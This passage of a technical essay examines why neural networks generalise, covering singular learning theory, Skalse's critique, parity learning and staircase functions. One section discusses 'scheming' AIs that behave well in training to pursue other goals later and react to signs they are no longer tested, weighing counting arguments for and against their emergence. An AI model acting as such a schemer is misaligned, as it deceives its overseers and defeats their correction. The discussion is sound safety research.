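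Vaintrob argues that this kind of near-degeneracy is normal. When one approximates a weight matrix from a trained network by a product of two smaller matrices, $\lambda$ depends on how many of the original matrix's singular values are exactly zero. In practice the singular values fall off gradually, with the $i$th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. If $\alpha = 0.4$, the 100th is 16% of the first and the 1,000th is 6%, so there is no natural cutoff for treating the rest as zero. He reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong power law. His other example is a network that learns modular addition. A different theory correctly predicts that network's free energy from the statistical distribution of its neurons' weights, and the resulting coefficient is irrational, so it can't equal $\lambda$, which must be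 rational.

The lack of levelling off in Pythia-1B supports this objection, since that is what one would expect if directions of every steepness blend into one another.

Defenders of the approach concede part of the point. Murfet says that neglected terms in the formula could prevent the predicted phase transitions from appearing in real systems, and that their relevance to very large models is an open empirical question. He replies that researchers looked for the transitions and found them in toy models, and found similar stages in small transformers. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) likewise presents Bayesian learning as an idealised model of SGD whose predictions need testing on real networks.

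Another reply is that a measurement can be useful without reaching the limit. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that the temperature acts like a resolution setting, with the sampler ignoring details of the loss below a certain scale. For $a^2x$ with a target of 0.01, a coarse measurement would give about 1/4, which is the relevant value for a learner with little data. This is a reasonable defence of $\hat\lambda$ as a measure of complexity at a chosen scale. But Watanabe's theorems are about the limit, so they do not guarantee that a coarse measurement predicts the free energy or the error on new data. Vaintrob values many of the same experiments, and would describe $\hat\lambda$ as a heat capacity, a quantity from physics that can be measured at any temperature, whether or not a singularity explains it.

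## Whether a bias in the map explains generalisation

Singular learning theory connects the volume around a solution to its error on new data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI alignment researcher Joar Skalse argues that a bias in the parameter-function map, rather than this connection, explains why neural networks generalise. Proponents of the theory replied at length, and the two sides ended up agreeing about most of the mathematics but still disagreed about what it explains.

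### Skalse's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand how a learner generalises, one must understand its inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with parameters depends on its prior over the parameters and its parameter-function map.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. So the theory cannot explain generalisation.

The first premise is about limited data. With unlimited data, Skalse notes, classical theory already guarantees that any finite-capacity learner that minimises its training error will find nearly the best function it can express. The second premise is close to a definition, although for a network trained by SGD it would have to include the optimiser. Skalse thinks the optimiser makes little difference, but the experiments comparing SGD with random sampling suggest that it sometimes makes a large one.

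Critics dispute the third premise. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objects that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, so the theory does take the map into account. He adds that Watanabe's $\lambda/n$ rule for the error of a Bayesian learner is a result about generalisation.

Foré is right that $\lambda$ depends on the map, but Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of maps, including maps that favour complicated functions. Similarly, the formula for a pendulum's period holds for any length but gives a period only once the length is known. The third premise is true if it means that the theorems assume nothing about which functions the map favours. On that reading, the argument shows only that the theory cannot explain generalisation without further facts about neural networks.

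### The polynomial example

Skalse supports the argument with a model that has 15 weights and can express any polynomial of degree four:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15} .$$

If the only training example is $x = 1$ with $y = 1$, the functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it. The constant seems the most sensible guess, but according to Skalse $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function. The theory would then predict a preference for a complicated function.

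One can check this by treating each function in turn as the true one and letting the inputs vary over an interval. The excess loss is then small only if all five coefficients are nearly right, so it behaves like the sum of their squared errors. Each error contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, however many weights the coefficient has. The total is 5/2 for both $x^4$ and the constant, so $\lambda$ does not distinguish them.

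The multiplicity $m$, which sets the power of the logarithm in the volume law, differs between $x^4$ and the constant. A product of $k$ weights has multiplicity $k$ if its target is 0 and multiplicity 1 otherwise. For a sum of terms that share no weights, the total multiplicity is 1 plus the sum of the amounts by which each term's multiplicity exceeds 1. If the true function is $x^4$, the total is $1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11$. If it is the constant, the last term contributes 0 instead of 4, so the total is 7. A higher multiplicity means more volume, so $x^4$ is still favoured, but for a different reason from the one Skalse gives.

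Comments on the post quote the formula with the coefficients in the opposite order, probably from an earlier version, and the order matters:

| Version of the model | $\lambda$ for both functions | $m$ for the constant 1 | $m$ for $x^4$ | More volume near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight for $x^4$, five for the constant | 5/2 | 7 | 11 | $x^4$ |
| One weight for the constant, five for $x^4$ | 5/2 | 11 | 7 | The constant |

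Skalse's intuition about directions is correct to first order. At the most degenerate parameters for $x^4$, where $\theta_1 = 1$ and all other weights are 0, 14 of the 15 directions leave the function unchanged to first order, compared with 13 for the constant. But $\lambda$ also depends on how the function changes at higher orders, which this count leaves out.

A second difficulty is that the actual training set contains only one example, at $x = 1$, where the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. $\theta_1$ enters that sum on its own, so changing $\theta_1$ always changes the sum. The interpolating parameters therefore form a smooth surface, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$ at every point. On this training set, the theory's leading terms favour neither the constant nor $x^4$.

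The map itself does have a strong bias. If all the weights are drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, the coefficients are about 5,300 times as likely to all come within 0.01 of those of $0.5x^4$ as of those of the constant 0.5. Most of the factors in this ratio cancel, leaving the probability that a product of five weights lies within 0.01 of 0, which is 51%, divided by the probability that it lies within 0.01 of 0.5, which is 0.0096%. If the weights range over $[-2, 2]$ instead, the ratio is only about 25. So the example supports Skalse's claim that one needs to know the map and the prior, even though his reason for it does not hold.

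### A version that works

A smaller model gives the result Skalse wanted. Take

$$f(x) = a^3 + bx^4 .$$

If the true function is $x^4$, the excess loss near $a = 0$, $b = 1$ behaves like $a^6 + (b-1)^2$. The sixth power contributes 1/6 and the square 1/2, so $\lambda = 2/3$. If the true function is the constant 1, the cube has a nonzero slope at $a = 1$, so both terms are squares and $\lambda = 1$.

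The difference in volume is large. To keep $a^3$ within 0.001 of 0, $a$ can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. To keep it within 0.001 of 1, $a$ can move only about 0.0003 from 1 in either direction, a range 300 times smaller. By the $\lambda/n$ rule, this learner needs 1.5 times as many examples to learn the constant as to learn $x^4$ to the same expected error.

Moving the cube to the other coefficient gives $f(x) = a + b^3x^4$. This model can express the same functions, but now the constant has $\lambda = 2/3$ and $x^4$ has $\lambda = 1$. Both models satisfy the theory's assumptions, and the theory correctly predicts which function each favours. But it gives no reason to expect real networks to resemble the second model more than the first.

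One commenter objects that examples like Skalse's are pathological, because the same symmetries exist throughout their parameter space. The hidden symmetries of ReLU networks can appear when the function becomes simpler, for instance when two neighbouring pieces line up and the bend between them can move without changing the function. Simpler functions would then have more degenerate parameters. Skalse agrees that the example is artificial and that $\lambda$ is probably related to simplicity in neural networks, but argues that this is a fact about networks that does not follow from the theorems.

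### Whether the most degenerate points dominate

Skalse also doubts the idea that, because a few highly degenerate points should eventually dominate the posterior, one could understand a network by studying them. His example is the loss $\min(|x|, |y|)$, which is zero along both axes. A random walk that prefers low loss will mostly be somewhere along the axes and only occasionally near the origin, where they cross. Watanabe's theorems do not cover this loss because it has corners.

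The model $abx$ with target slope 0 has a smooth loss, $(ab)^2$, and the theorems apply. Its posterior does concentrate at the origin in the limit, but very slowly. After a million examples the learner has ruled out most parameters with $|ab|$ above about 0.001. If the weights come from $[-1, 1]$, the share of the remaining volume in which at least one weight exceeds 0.1 in size is

$$\frac{2\ln 10}{1 + \ln 1000} \approx 58\% .$$

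So the crossing does not yet dominate in a model with two weights and a million examples. A difference in $\lambda$ would take effect faster than this difference in multiplicity.

### The replies from Murfet and Vaintrob

Daniel Murfet replied by dividing the puzzle into two questions. The first is how overparameterised models can generalise at all, when classical rules penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people use. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, if one accepts its idealisations. The second is harder, and he calls the existing results "far from resolving" it. Answering it would require explaining what distinguishes networks from other degenerate models and what makes a dataset natural.

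Skalse agreed that this was exactly his criticism. He added that the question of possibility was never very mysterious to a Bayesian, who can give some probability to every computable function without overfitting. Murfet conceded that some readers wrongly believed the theory explains why networks generalise. He thinks it is mainly useful for studying phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training.

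They still differ about how much progress the theory represents. Murfet points to Watanabe's formula for the expected loss of a parameter vector drawn from the posterior,

$$G(n) \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is the best achievable loss and $\nu$ is a second coefficient, called the singular fluctuation. The puzzle then becomes why $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are all small for networks on natural data. Skalse agrees that this is a real reduction but expects to get further by studying the map directly. The two approaches overlap, because anyone who wants to calculate $\lambda$ for a network has to study its map.

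Dmitry Vaintrob's reply is less conciliatory. He argues that one should understand learning relative to the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights), and that a function's Kolmogorov complexity matters little to how a network learns it. He suggests that working out Skalse's intuition carefully leads to something like the learning coefficient.

Vaintrob is right that a short program may be hard for a network to find. But the loss landscape on the training data cannot determine how a model generalises. On the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, the models

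$$f(x) = a^3 + bx^4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = b + a^3x^4$$

have the same loss, $(a^3 + b - 1)^2$, for every choice of weights. From $a = 0.1$, $b = 0$, gradient flow takes both models to the same point, $a \approx 0.143$, $b \approx 0.997$. At $x = 2$ one of them then predicts 15.96 and the other 1.04. The loss landscape over all possible inputs would distinguish the two, but it depends on the correct answers to inputs that the learner has not seen.

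### Whether the world rewards simplicity

Skalse explains generalisation by arguing that the map strongly favours simple functions and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. Even if both claims hold, networks will generalise only if the correct functions tend to be simple. Skalse says so in the discussion, and describes this tendency as "an assumption about the real world" that cannot be established mathematically.

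The two-weight example shows how much it helps when the map's bias matches the true slopes. With weights drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, $abx$ gives more probability than $wx$ to slopes smaller in size than $1/e \approx 0.37$, and less to larger ones. One way to measure the effect is to encode the true slopes to some fixed precision using each model's prior. If the true slopes are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the code based on $abx$ takes 0.83 bits more per slope on average than the code based on $wx$. If the true slopes are themselves products of two such uniform numbers, the code based on $wx$ takes 0.61 bits more.

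No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner beats chance when averaged over all possible functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose a function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) agree with these examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0.

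Most people would guess $f(x) = x$, which gives 0. The function

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits and gives 9. It looks contrived, but a learner cannot exclude it just by choosing a small class of functions. The linear functions form a class of 361, and so do the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$, one of which is the contrived function. Classical theory recommends a small class without determining which one.

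Experience alone cannot settle the matter either. Even if simple functions have worked on every past problem, we still have to assume that the next problem will resemble the past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to sequences of problems, and extend the point to evolution. In a hypothetical population, each creature computes one fixed function and survives only if it gives the right output each day. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

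Ebtekar and colleagues base their solution on Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. The usual objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. They fix the language by letting programs use all the information the learner already has, including existing software and data. The learner then favours accessible functions, meaning those that a short program can produce with the help of that information. They prove that another method can beat this learner by a large margin only if that method's code already contains extra information about the data.

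This theorem justifies the bias without assuming that the world is simple. But it guarantees only that no realistic alternative does much better, which would be true even if every method failed. Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed. As one way a network might approximate Solomonoff induction, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues showing that small networks occupy a disproportionate share of parameter space. They leave open whether this preference for small networks extends to short programs in general.

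Sterkenburg and colleagues examine the gap philosophically. In classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of functions to good generalisation, whatever the world is like. Recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of individual functions, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

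They discuss three ways to defend the assumption. The first is to say that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. People might treat the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, but then its simplicity cannot also explain that success. The second is to say that people make data simple by the way they collect and organise it, though this fits curated image datasets better than text from the internet. The third and most modest is to identify the regularities of one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that networks succeed on photographs because they can exploit particular statistical patterns that natural images share.

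The domain-by-domain defence seems the most promising because researchers can test it. It also fits the finding that the best activation function depends on the kind of data. But accepting it means giving up the idea that one bias explains generalisation everywhere.

### Wilson's case that there is no mystery

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning needs no special theory of generalisation. According to Wilson, a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions will generalise, whether it is a network or a polynomial, and bounds that are decades old already cover this case. One of them applies to any list of functions $h$ with prior probabilities $P(h)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function on the list satisfies

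$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

To apply it, one trains a network by any method, compresses it, and gives it a prior probability of roughly $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the size of the compressed file in bits. The size of the uncompressed network does not matter.

Suppose a network with no errors on 50,000 training images compresses to 8,000 bits. The bound then limits its true error to about 24% with 95% confidence. In the random-label experiment, the same architecture memorises 50,000 random labels from ten classes. The trained network encodes those labels, so it almost never compresses below about 166,000 bits. The square root in the bound then exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

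Wilson is therefore right that accounting for both runs does not require a new kind of theory. But the bound starts from a trained network that fits the data and compresses well. It does not explain why training finds such a network among all those that fit. Explaining that requires facts about the map, the optimiser and the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argue that these bounds are informative only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he names representation learning as one way networks are relatively distinctive.

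More broadly, Wilson advises preferring a structure without requiring it, and he cites an experiment that supports this. Molecules behave the same way when rotated, and a model with only a preference for rotational symmetry did as well on them as a model with the symmetry built in. On data with only approximate symmetry, or none, the flexible model did much better. A mild preference is safer than a strict rule when one is unsure how well a structure matches the world, but it helps only if the structure does match.

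### Counting functions and counting parameters

A dispute in AI safety also depends on how to weigh the functions that fit the training data. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that training is likely to produce schemers because there are "more" of them. A system with almost any long-term goal could earn high reward by scheming, whereas one that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

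Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all the examples. Practically none of these functions gets even half of the other sums right, yet trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that one cannot treat all possibilities as equally likely. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

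Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. They answer that overfitting also seemed possible in many ways.

According to later commenters, Evan Hubinger replied that the mistake was to count functions instead of parameter settings, since more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. The guess-and-check experiments support this, because randomly drawn settings that fitted a few images did much better than chance on new ones. Counting parameter settings therefore does not lead to the absurd conclusion that networks never generalise.

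The correction also removes the simple argument for schemers, since a long list of possible goals no longer settles anything. One commenter restates the argument in terms of program length. An instruction to pursue whatever goal the next bits happen to specify is shorter than an instruction to pursue one particular goal, because the next bits can be anything. To see what this involves, suppose it takes $g$ bits to specify the intended goal, and that a schemer needs $d$ extra bits of machinery for deception. If every other goal leads to scheming, the odds in favour of a schemer are about

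$$2^{g} \times 2^{-d} = 2^{\,g-d} .$$

With $g = 20$, schemers are about 1,000 times as likely if $d = 10$ and about 1,000 times less likely if $d = 30$. Nobody has measured $g$ or $d$ for a real network, and the model may be wrong. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks store a goal in a separate place.

The two sides also have different reasons for expecting $d$ to be large or small. Belrose and Pope note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. This counts against schemers, but it is unclear how much, because a useful language model must also respond to small changes such as an added "not". The commenter argues that an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous will already be able to plan and deceive. Scheming would then require little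 extra machinery, and most of the disagreement would be about $g$.

Commenters on the essay also discuss an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training episodes corrected this. A vast number of strange policies would also have fitted those episodes, so the result counts against the claim that training almost always produces an unintended goal. But this system could not have schemed, because it had no understanding of its own training.

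## Functions the map contains but training does not find

A function can occupy a fair share of parameter space and still be hard for gradient descent to reach from its starting point. In the model $abx$, slopes near 1 and near −1 occupy equal volumes, since reversing the sign of $a$ turns one into the other. Suppose training starts at $a = 0.01$, $b = 0.0099$ and uses the single input $x = 1$. If the target is 1, the slope gets halfway there at time 4.6. If the target is −1, one weight has to change sign, so the weights first move towards the saddle at the origin, and the slope gets halfway only at time 9.9.

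In this example the longer route only doubles the training time. For some functions of many inputs, the time grows so fast that training never finishes in practice.

### Parity

Each of the $n$ input bits is +1 or −1. The parity of $k$ chosen bits is their product, equivalent to their XOR (exclusive or) in 0/1 notation. The learner receives random inputs with their labels and must identify the $k$ bits that determine the label.

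*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that suitable weights exist with a simple construction that uses $k+1$ threshold units, however large $n$ is. For $k = 2$, the three units output +1 when $x_1 + x_2$ is at least −2, 0 and 2 respectively, and −1 otherwise. Adding their outputs with weights 1, −1 and 1 gives $x_1x_2$.

Lack of data is not the obstacle either. With $n = 31$ and $k = 4$ there are 31,465 possible sets of bits, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right set. Gaussian elimination can find it quickly, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 0/1 notation.

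Gradient descent has trouble learning parities because it averages over examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, start from the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that includes three of the four correct bits is therefore 50% accurate, the same as a guess that includes none.

The gradient still carries some information about which bits matter. Barak and colleagues consider one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, with a loss that rewards agreement between its output and the label $y$. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on bit $i$ is half the average of $y\,x_i$ over the inputs that switch the neuron on, because the neuron is on with probability ½. The product $y\,x_i$ is the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits if bit $i$ matters, and a parity of $k+1$ bits if it doesn't. The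 neuron is on when most bits are +1, and having most bits at +1 is slightly less correlated with a parity of $k+1$ bits than with a parity of $k-1$ bits. The table applies their exact formula to 31 bits.

| Relevant bits $k$ | Possible sets | Gradient, relevant bit | Gradient, irrelevant bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 465 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 96 |
| 4 | 31,465 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | 81,000 |
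| 6 | 736,281 | 0.00028 | 0.000055 | 6.5 million |

The table gives the absolute values of the gradients. The last column is the number of examples one must average over before the random error in the gradient is as small as the gradient for a relevant bit. For fixed $k$, this number grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$, so with $k = 4$, doubling the number of input bits multiplies it by about 8.

A different architecture cannot avoid this cost if the gradients are noisy. Suppose a learner asks for $T$ averages over the data and receives each with an error of up to $\tau$. Because parities are uncorrelated, one such average can distinguish only about $1/\tau^2$ of the candidates from the rest, so finding the right one requires

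$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \ge c\, n^k$$

for some constant $c$. With very precise gradients and a specially designed network, SGD can escape this bound.

In experiments, ordinary networks came fairly close to the limit. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on up to 30 bits with $k$ up to 4. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every setting found the parity within 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. The loss usually stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly.

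In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, though some would have if training were a random search. The running time depended mainly on the starting weights, not on the random order of examples. The weights on the relevant bits were growing throughout the plateau. Barak and colleagues proved this for a network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs, much as $abx$ multiplies two weights. The weight on each relevant bit follows $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$, and the others stay fixed. With four blocks of 100 inputs and all weights starting at 1, the error stays above 49% for about 96% of the training time.

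So a function's small volume in parameter space can also make it look harder to learn than it is. Barak and colleagues note that a random network comes close to a sparse parity with probability exponentially small in $n$. Finding such a network by drawing parameters at random would take far longer than SGD does.

Later work strengthened both the positive and the negative results. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a version of SGD that uses only the signs of the gradients learns a $k$-sparse parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples. The older lower bounds prove only that every method fails on some parity, so they don't explain why networks fail on a particular one, such as the parity of all $n$ bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent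 with small perturbations on ReLU networks with one hidden layer fails to learn any fixed parity above a minimal size.

Transformers can fail to learn full parity even when the training data almost completely determine the function. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on the parity of eight bits with 65,536 examples. Training accuracy across the five runs was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Only 256 different inputs exist, so any network that fitted a training set of this size would compute parity on practically every input. A Bayesian posterior would give parity nearly all the probability, but training did not find a network that fitted the data.

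### Pseudorandom functions

Parity is hard for gradient descent to learn but easy for Gaussian elimination, whereas pseudorandom functions are hard for every efficient learner. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns an output, such as a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin tosses without the key.

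In a comment on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman uses these functions to distinguish Bayesian learning from SGD. A moderately sized network can compute anything a moderately sized logic circuit can, so for each key there are weights that compute the function. Suppose the key has 128 bits and a Bayesian learner knows everything except the key. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 150 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. A learner that starts from the function prior needs more examples, roughly $\log_2(1/P(f))$. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, where all settings are equally likely, that is at most about 16 million examples. Either learner may need an astronomical amount of computation.

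If gradient descent could learn the function efficiently, a codebreaker could train a network on some of the outputs and test it on 10,000 others. If the outputs were truly random, the network would score 50%, give or take half a percentage point, so a score of 55% would show that the function is not random. Being able to show this would break the cryptography built on the function.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

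- Pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers rely on this, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.
- The size of the network, the number of examples and the number of training steps grow at most polynomially with the length of the key. With unlimited time, one could simply try every key.
- The key is random, and neither the architecture nor the starting weights contain information about it. Someone who knows the key could write the right weights by hand.

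This affects how to read the theorems about random interpolating networks. Suppose the small teacher network in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues computes a pseudorandom function. With enough examples, nearly all interpolating parameters generalise, consistent with the volume hypothesis, but no efficient optimiser can find any that do. An efficient optimiser that fits the training data must therefore end at one of the rare parameter vectors that memorise it. An optimiser normally needs a strong bias to miss the typical solutions, but here the limit on computation is enough to make it miss them.

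### Staircases and leap complexity

Some targets that contain a large parity are nevertheless cheap to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 .$$

The longer function is called a staircase. At the start of training, the term $x_1$ gives a clear gradient for the weight on that input. Once neurons respond to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ gives a clear gradient for the weight on $x_2$, and so on. The single product has no lower-degree terms to learn first, so SGD has to find all four inputs at once.

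Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the leap. List the terms of the target in some order and count how many new inputs each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes it smallest. They conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at every step needs about

$$n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\;1)}$$

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For $n = 100$ this gives:

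| Target | New inputs per term | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1, 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

SGD learns the staircase 10,000 times faster than the single product, even though the staircase has the longest formula. A function's short description is therefore not a reliable sign that SGD will learn it quickly.

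The advantage also depends on feature learning. A method with a fixed kernel, such as lazy training, needs on the order of $n^4$ examples, or 100 million, for all four targets, because that number depends on the largest product rather than the leap.

The conjecture excludes a few special combinations of coefficients, and Abbe and colleagues proved only part of it. Their theorems cover two-layer networks learning certain targets from normally distributed inputs, and assume that the layers are trained one at a time and that the size of the weights is restricted. In a simulation without these restrictions, they trained a network of 300 neurons with 100 binary inputs. The target had four terms, which were products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, and each product included all the inputs in the previous one. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss, as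 in saddle-to-saddle learning.

The order of learning matters for SGD because what the network has already learned changes the gradients for everything else, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner's posterior depends only on the prior and the data. Furman compares SGD's dependence on order to hysteresis in physics, where the state of a system depends on its history.

### Intermediate targets

Researchers can sometimes supply a staircase for a task that lacks one. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the parity of 8 to 256 bits in three ways.

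| Training target | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | 66% for 8 bits, 50% for longer inputs |
| The running parity at every position, in a single pass | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| The running parity written out step by step before the answer | 100% at every length |

In the single-pass runs, the network had to output $x_1$ at the first position, $x_1x_2$ at the second, and so on. These targets form a staircase across the positions. The theory of Abbe and colleagues does not cover transformers, but the same mechanism would explain the result. The successful single-pass runs show that suitable weights existed and that training on the final answer did not find them.

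More training steps did not help in a closely related task. He and colleagues trained networks to predict the sign of a product of permutations, which is a parity of the signs of the individual permutations. When the final sign was the only training target, accuracy was still between 46% and 51% after 120,000 steps.

The written-out version is easier still, because each step only has to combine the last running parity with the next bit. The network then relies on these written steps. When He and colleagues erased them before the answer, accuracy fell back to about 50%.

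Theorems also support this effect. Kim and Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a transformer can learn a $k$-bit parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate steps, whereas learning without them takes many iterations. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits when the steps are written out, and a much worse bound when they are not.

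More detailed feedback also helps with tasks other than parity. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to tell whether a given edge was present in a graph, which requires only a lookup. The networks failed when they received feedback on one answer per graph, but could learn the task when they received feedback on every edge. A reader of Furman's essay recalls a similar experiment with images, where the target was the XOR of $k$ simple classifications. Training stalled at around $k = 4$, but reached $k = 20$ when the network also received the individual classifications as targets.

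Sometimes the choice of training examples alone determines whether training finds a function that the map contains. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies whether a network can tell which points of a graph are connected. A simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this for every graph in which connected points are at most $3^L$ steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers, but training finds that general method only with the right data.

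### Paths as well as volumes

In He and colleagues' parity experiment, the final answer required the same function whichever targets they used, but changing the targets changed the loss and so the path that training took. Whether training can reach a function therefore depends on the loss, the data, the optimiser and the starting point, as well as on the map, which contributes the Jacobian at each point of the path.

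The comparisons of SGD with random sampling miss this problem because they include only networks that fit the training data. They can show that SGD finds typical solutions when it succeeds, but not which tasks it will succeed on. A full account of the map would have to describe both its volumes and its paths. The volumes determine which functions are common among those that fit. Predicting whether training reaches any of these functions, in what order it learns their parts, and how long that takes also requires knowing the paths. Furman likewise suggests that learnability depends on the paths the map provides between points.

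### Whether natural data contain such targets

One objection is that these targets are artificial and that real tasks rarely hide their structure so well. Parity is hard when all the bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, because no single bit is correlated with the answer. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 75%, then for $k = 4$ the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is $0.5^3 \times (1 - 0.5^2) \approx 0.09$, while for an irrelevant bit it is still zero. About a hundred examples are then enough for the relevant bits to begin to stand out. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs contain this kind of information.

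Natural data probably contain many clues to the function being learned. A photograph of a dog contains edges, fur and eyes, each of which helps a little by itself, and written text often includes the intermediate steps of an argument or calculation. Pseudorandom functions are at the opposite extreme, since cryptographers design them to have no such clues.

The reply is plausible, but some known failures involve ordinary operations, such as looking up an edge. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an even simpler task, a language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. For any vocabulary, some weights predict this language almost perfectly, but the language became harder for a transformer with 106 million non-embedding parameters to learn as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. These experiments used fixed training budgets, so they do not prove that longer training would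 fail.

The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because people mostly hear about the tasks that networks have learned. Barak and colleagues leave open how often language or programming tasks contain parts that resemble parity. If such parts are rare, the success of deep learning depends on useful functions being simple and also having parts that a network can learn one at a time.

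## The proposal to put programs between parameters and functions

A function that a network learns one part at a time resembles a computer program, which builds a complicated result from simple steps. Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits a set of examples. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman hypothesizes that training a network amounts to an efficient search of this kind that favors simple programs, and that the parameter-function map is the place to look for an explanation.

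### The argument for studying the map

The argument for the map runs as follows:

1. Deep learning works with many optimisers, step sizes and kinds of regularisation, so no single one of these is likely to be essential.
2. What the methods have in common is that every step follows the gradient of the loss on some examples.
3. The loss combines the map $F$ with a measure $\ell$ of how far a function is from the data.
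4. The measure $\ell$ is simple, and weaker methods such as polynomial approximation use the same one.
5. So the ability to learn, and the inductive bias, should come mainly from $F$.

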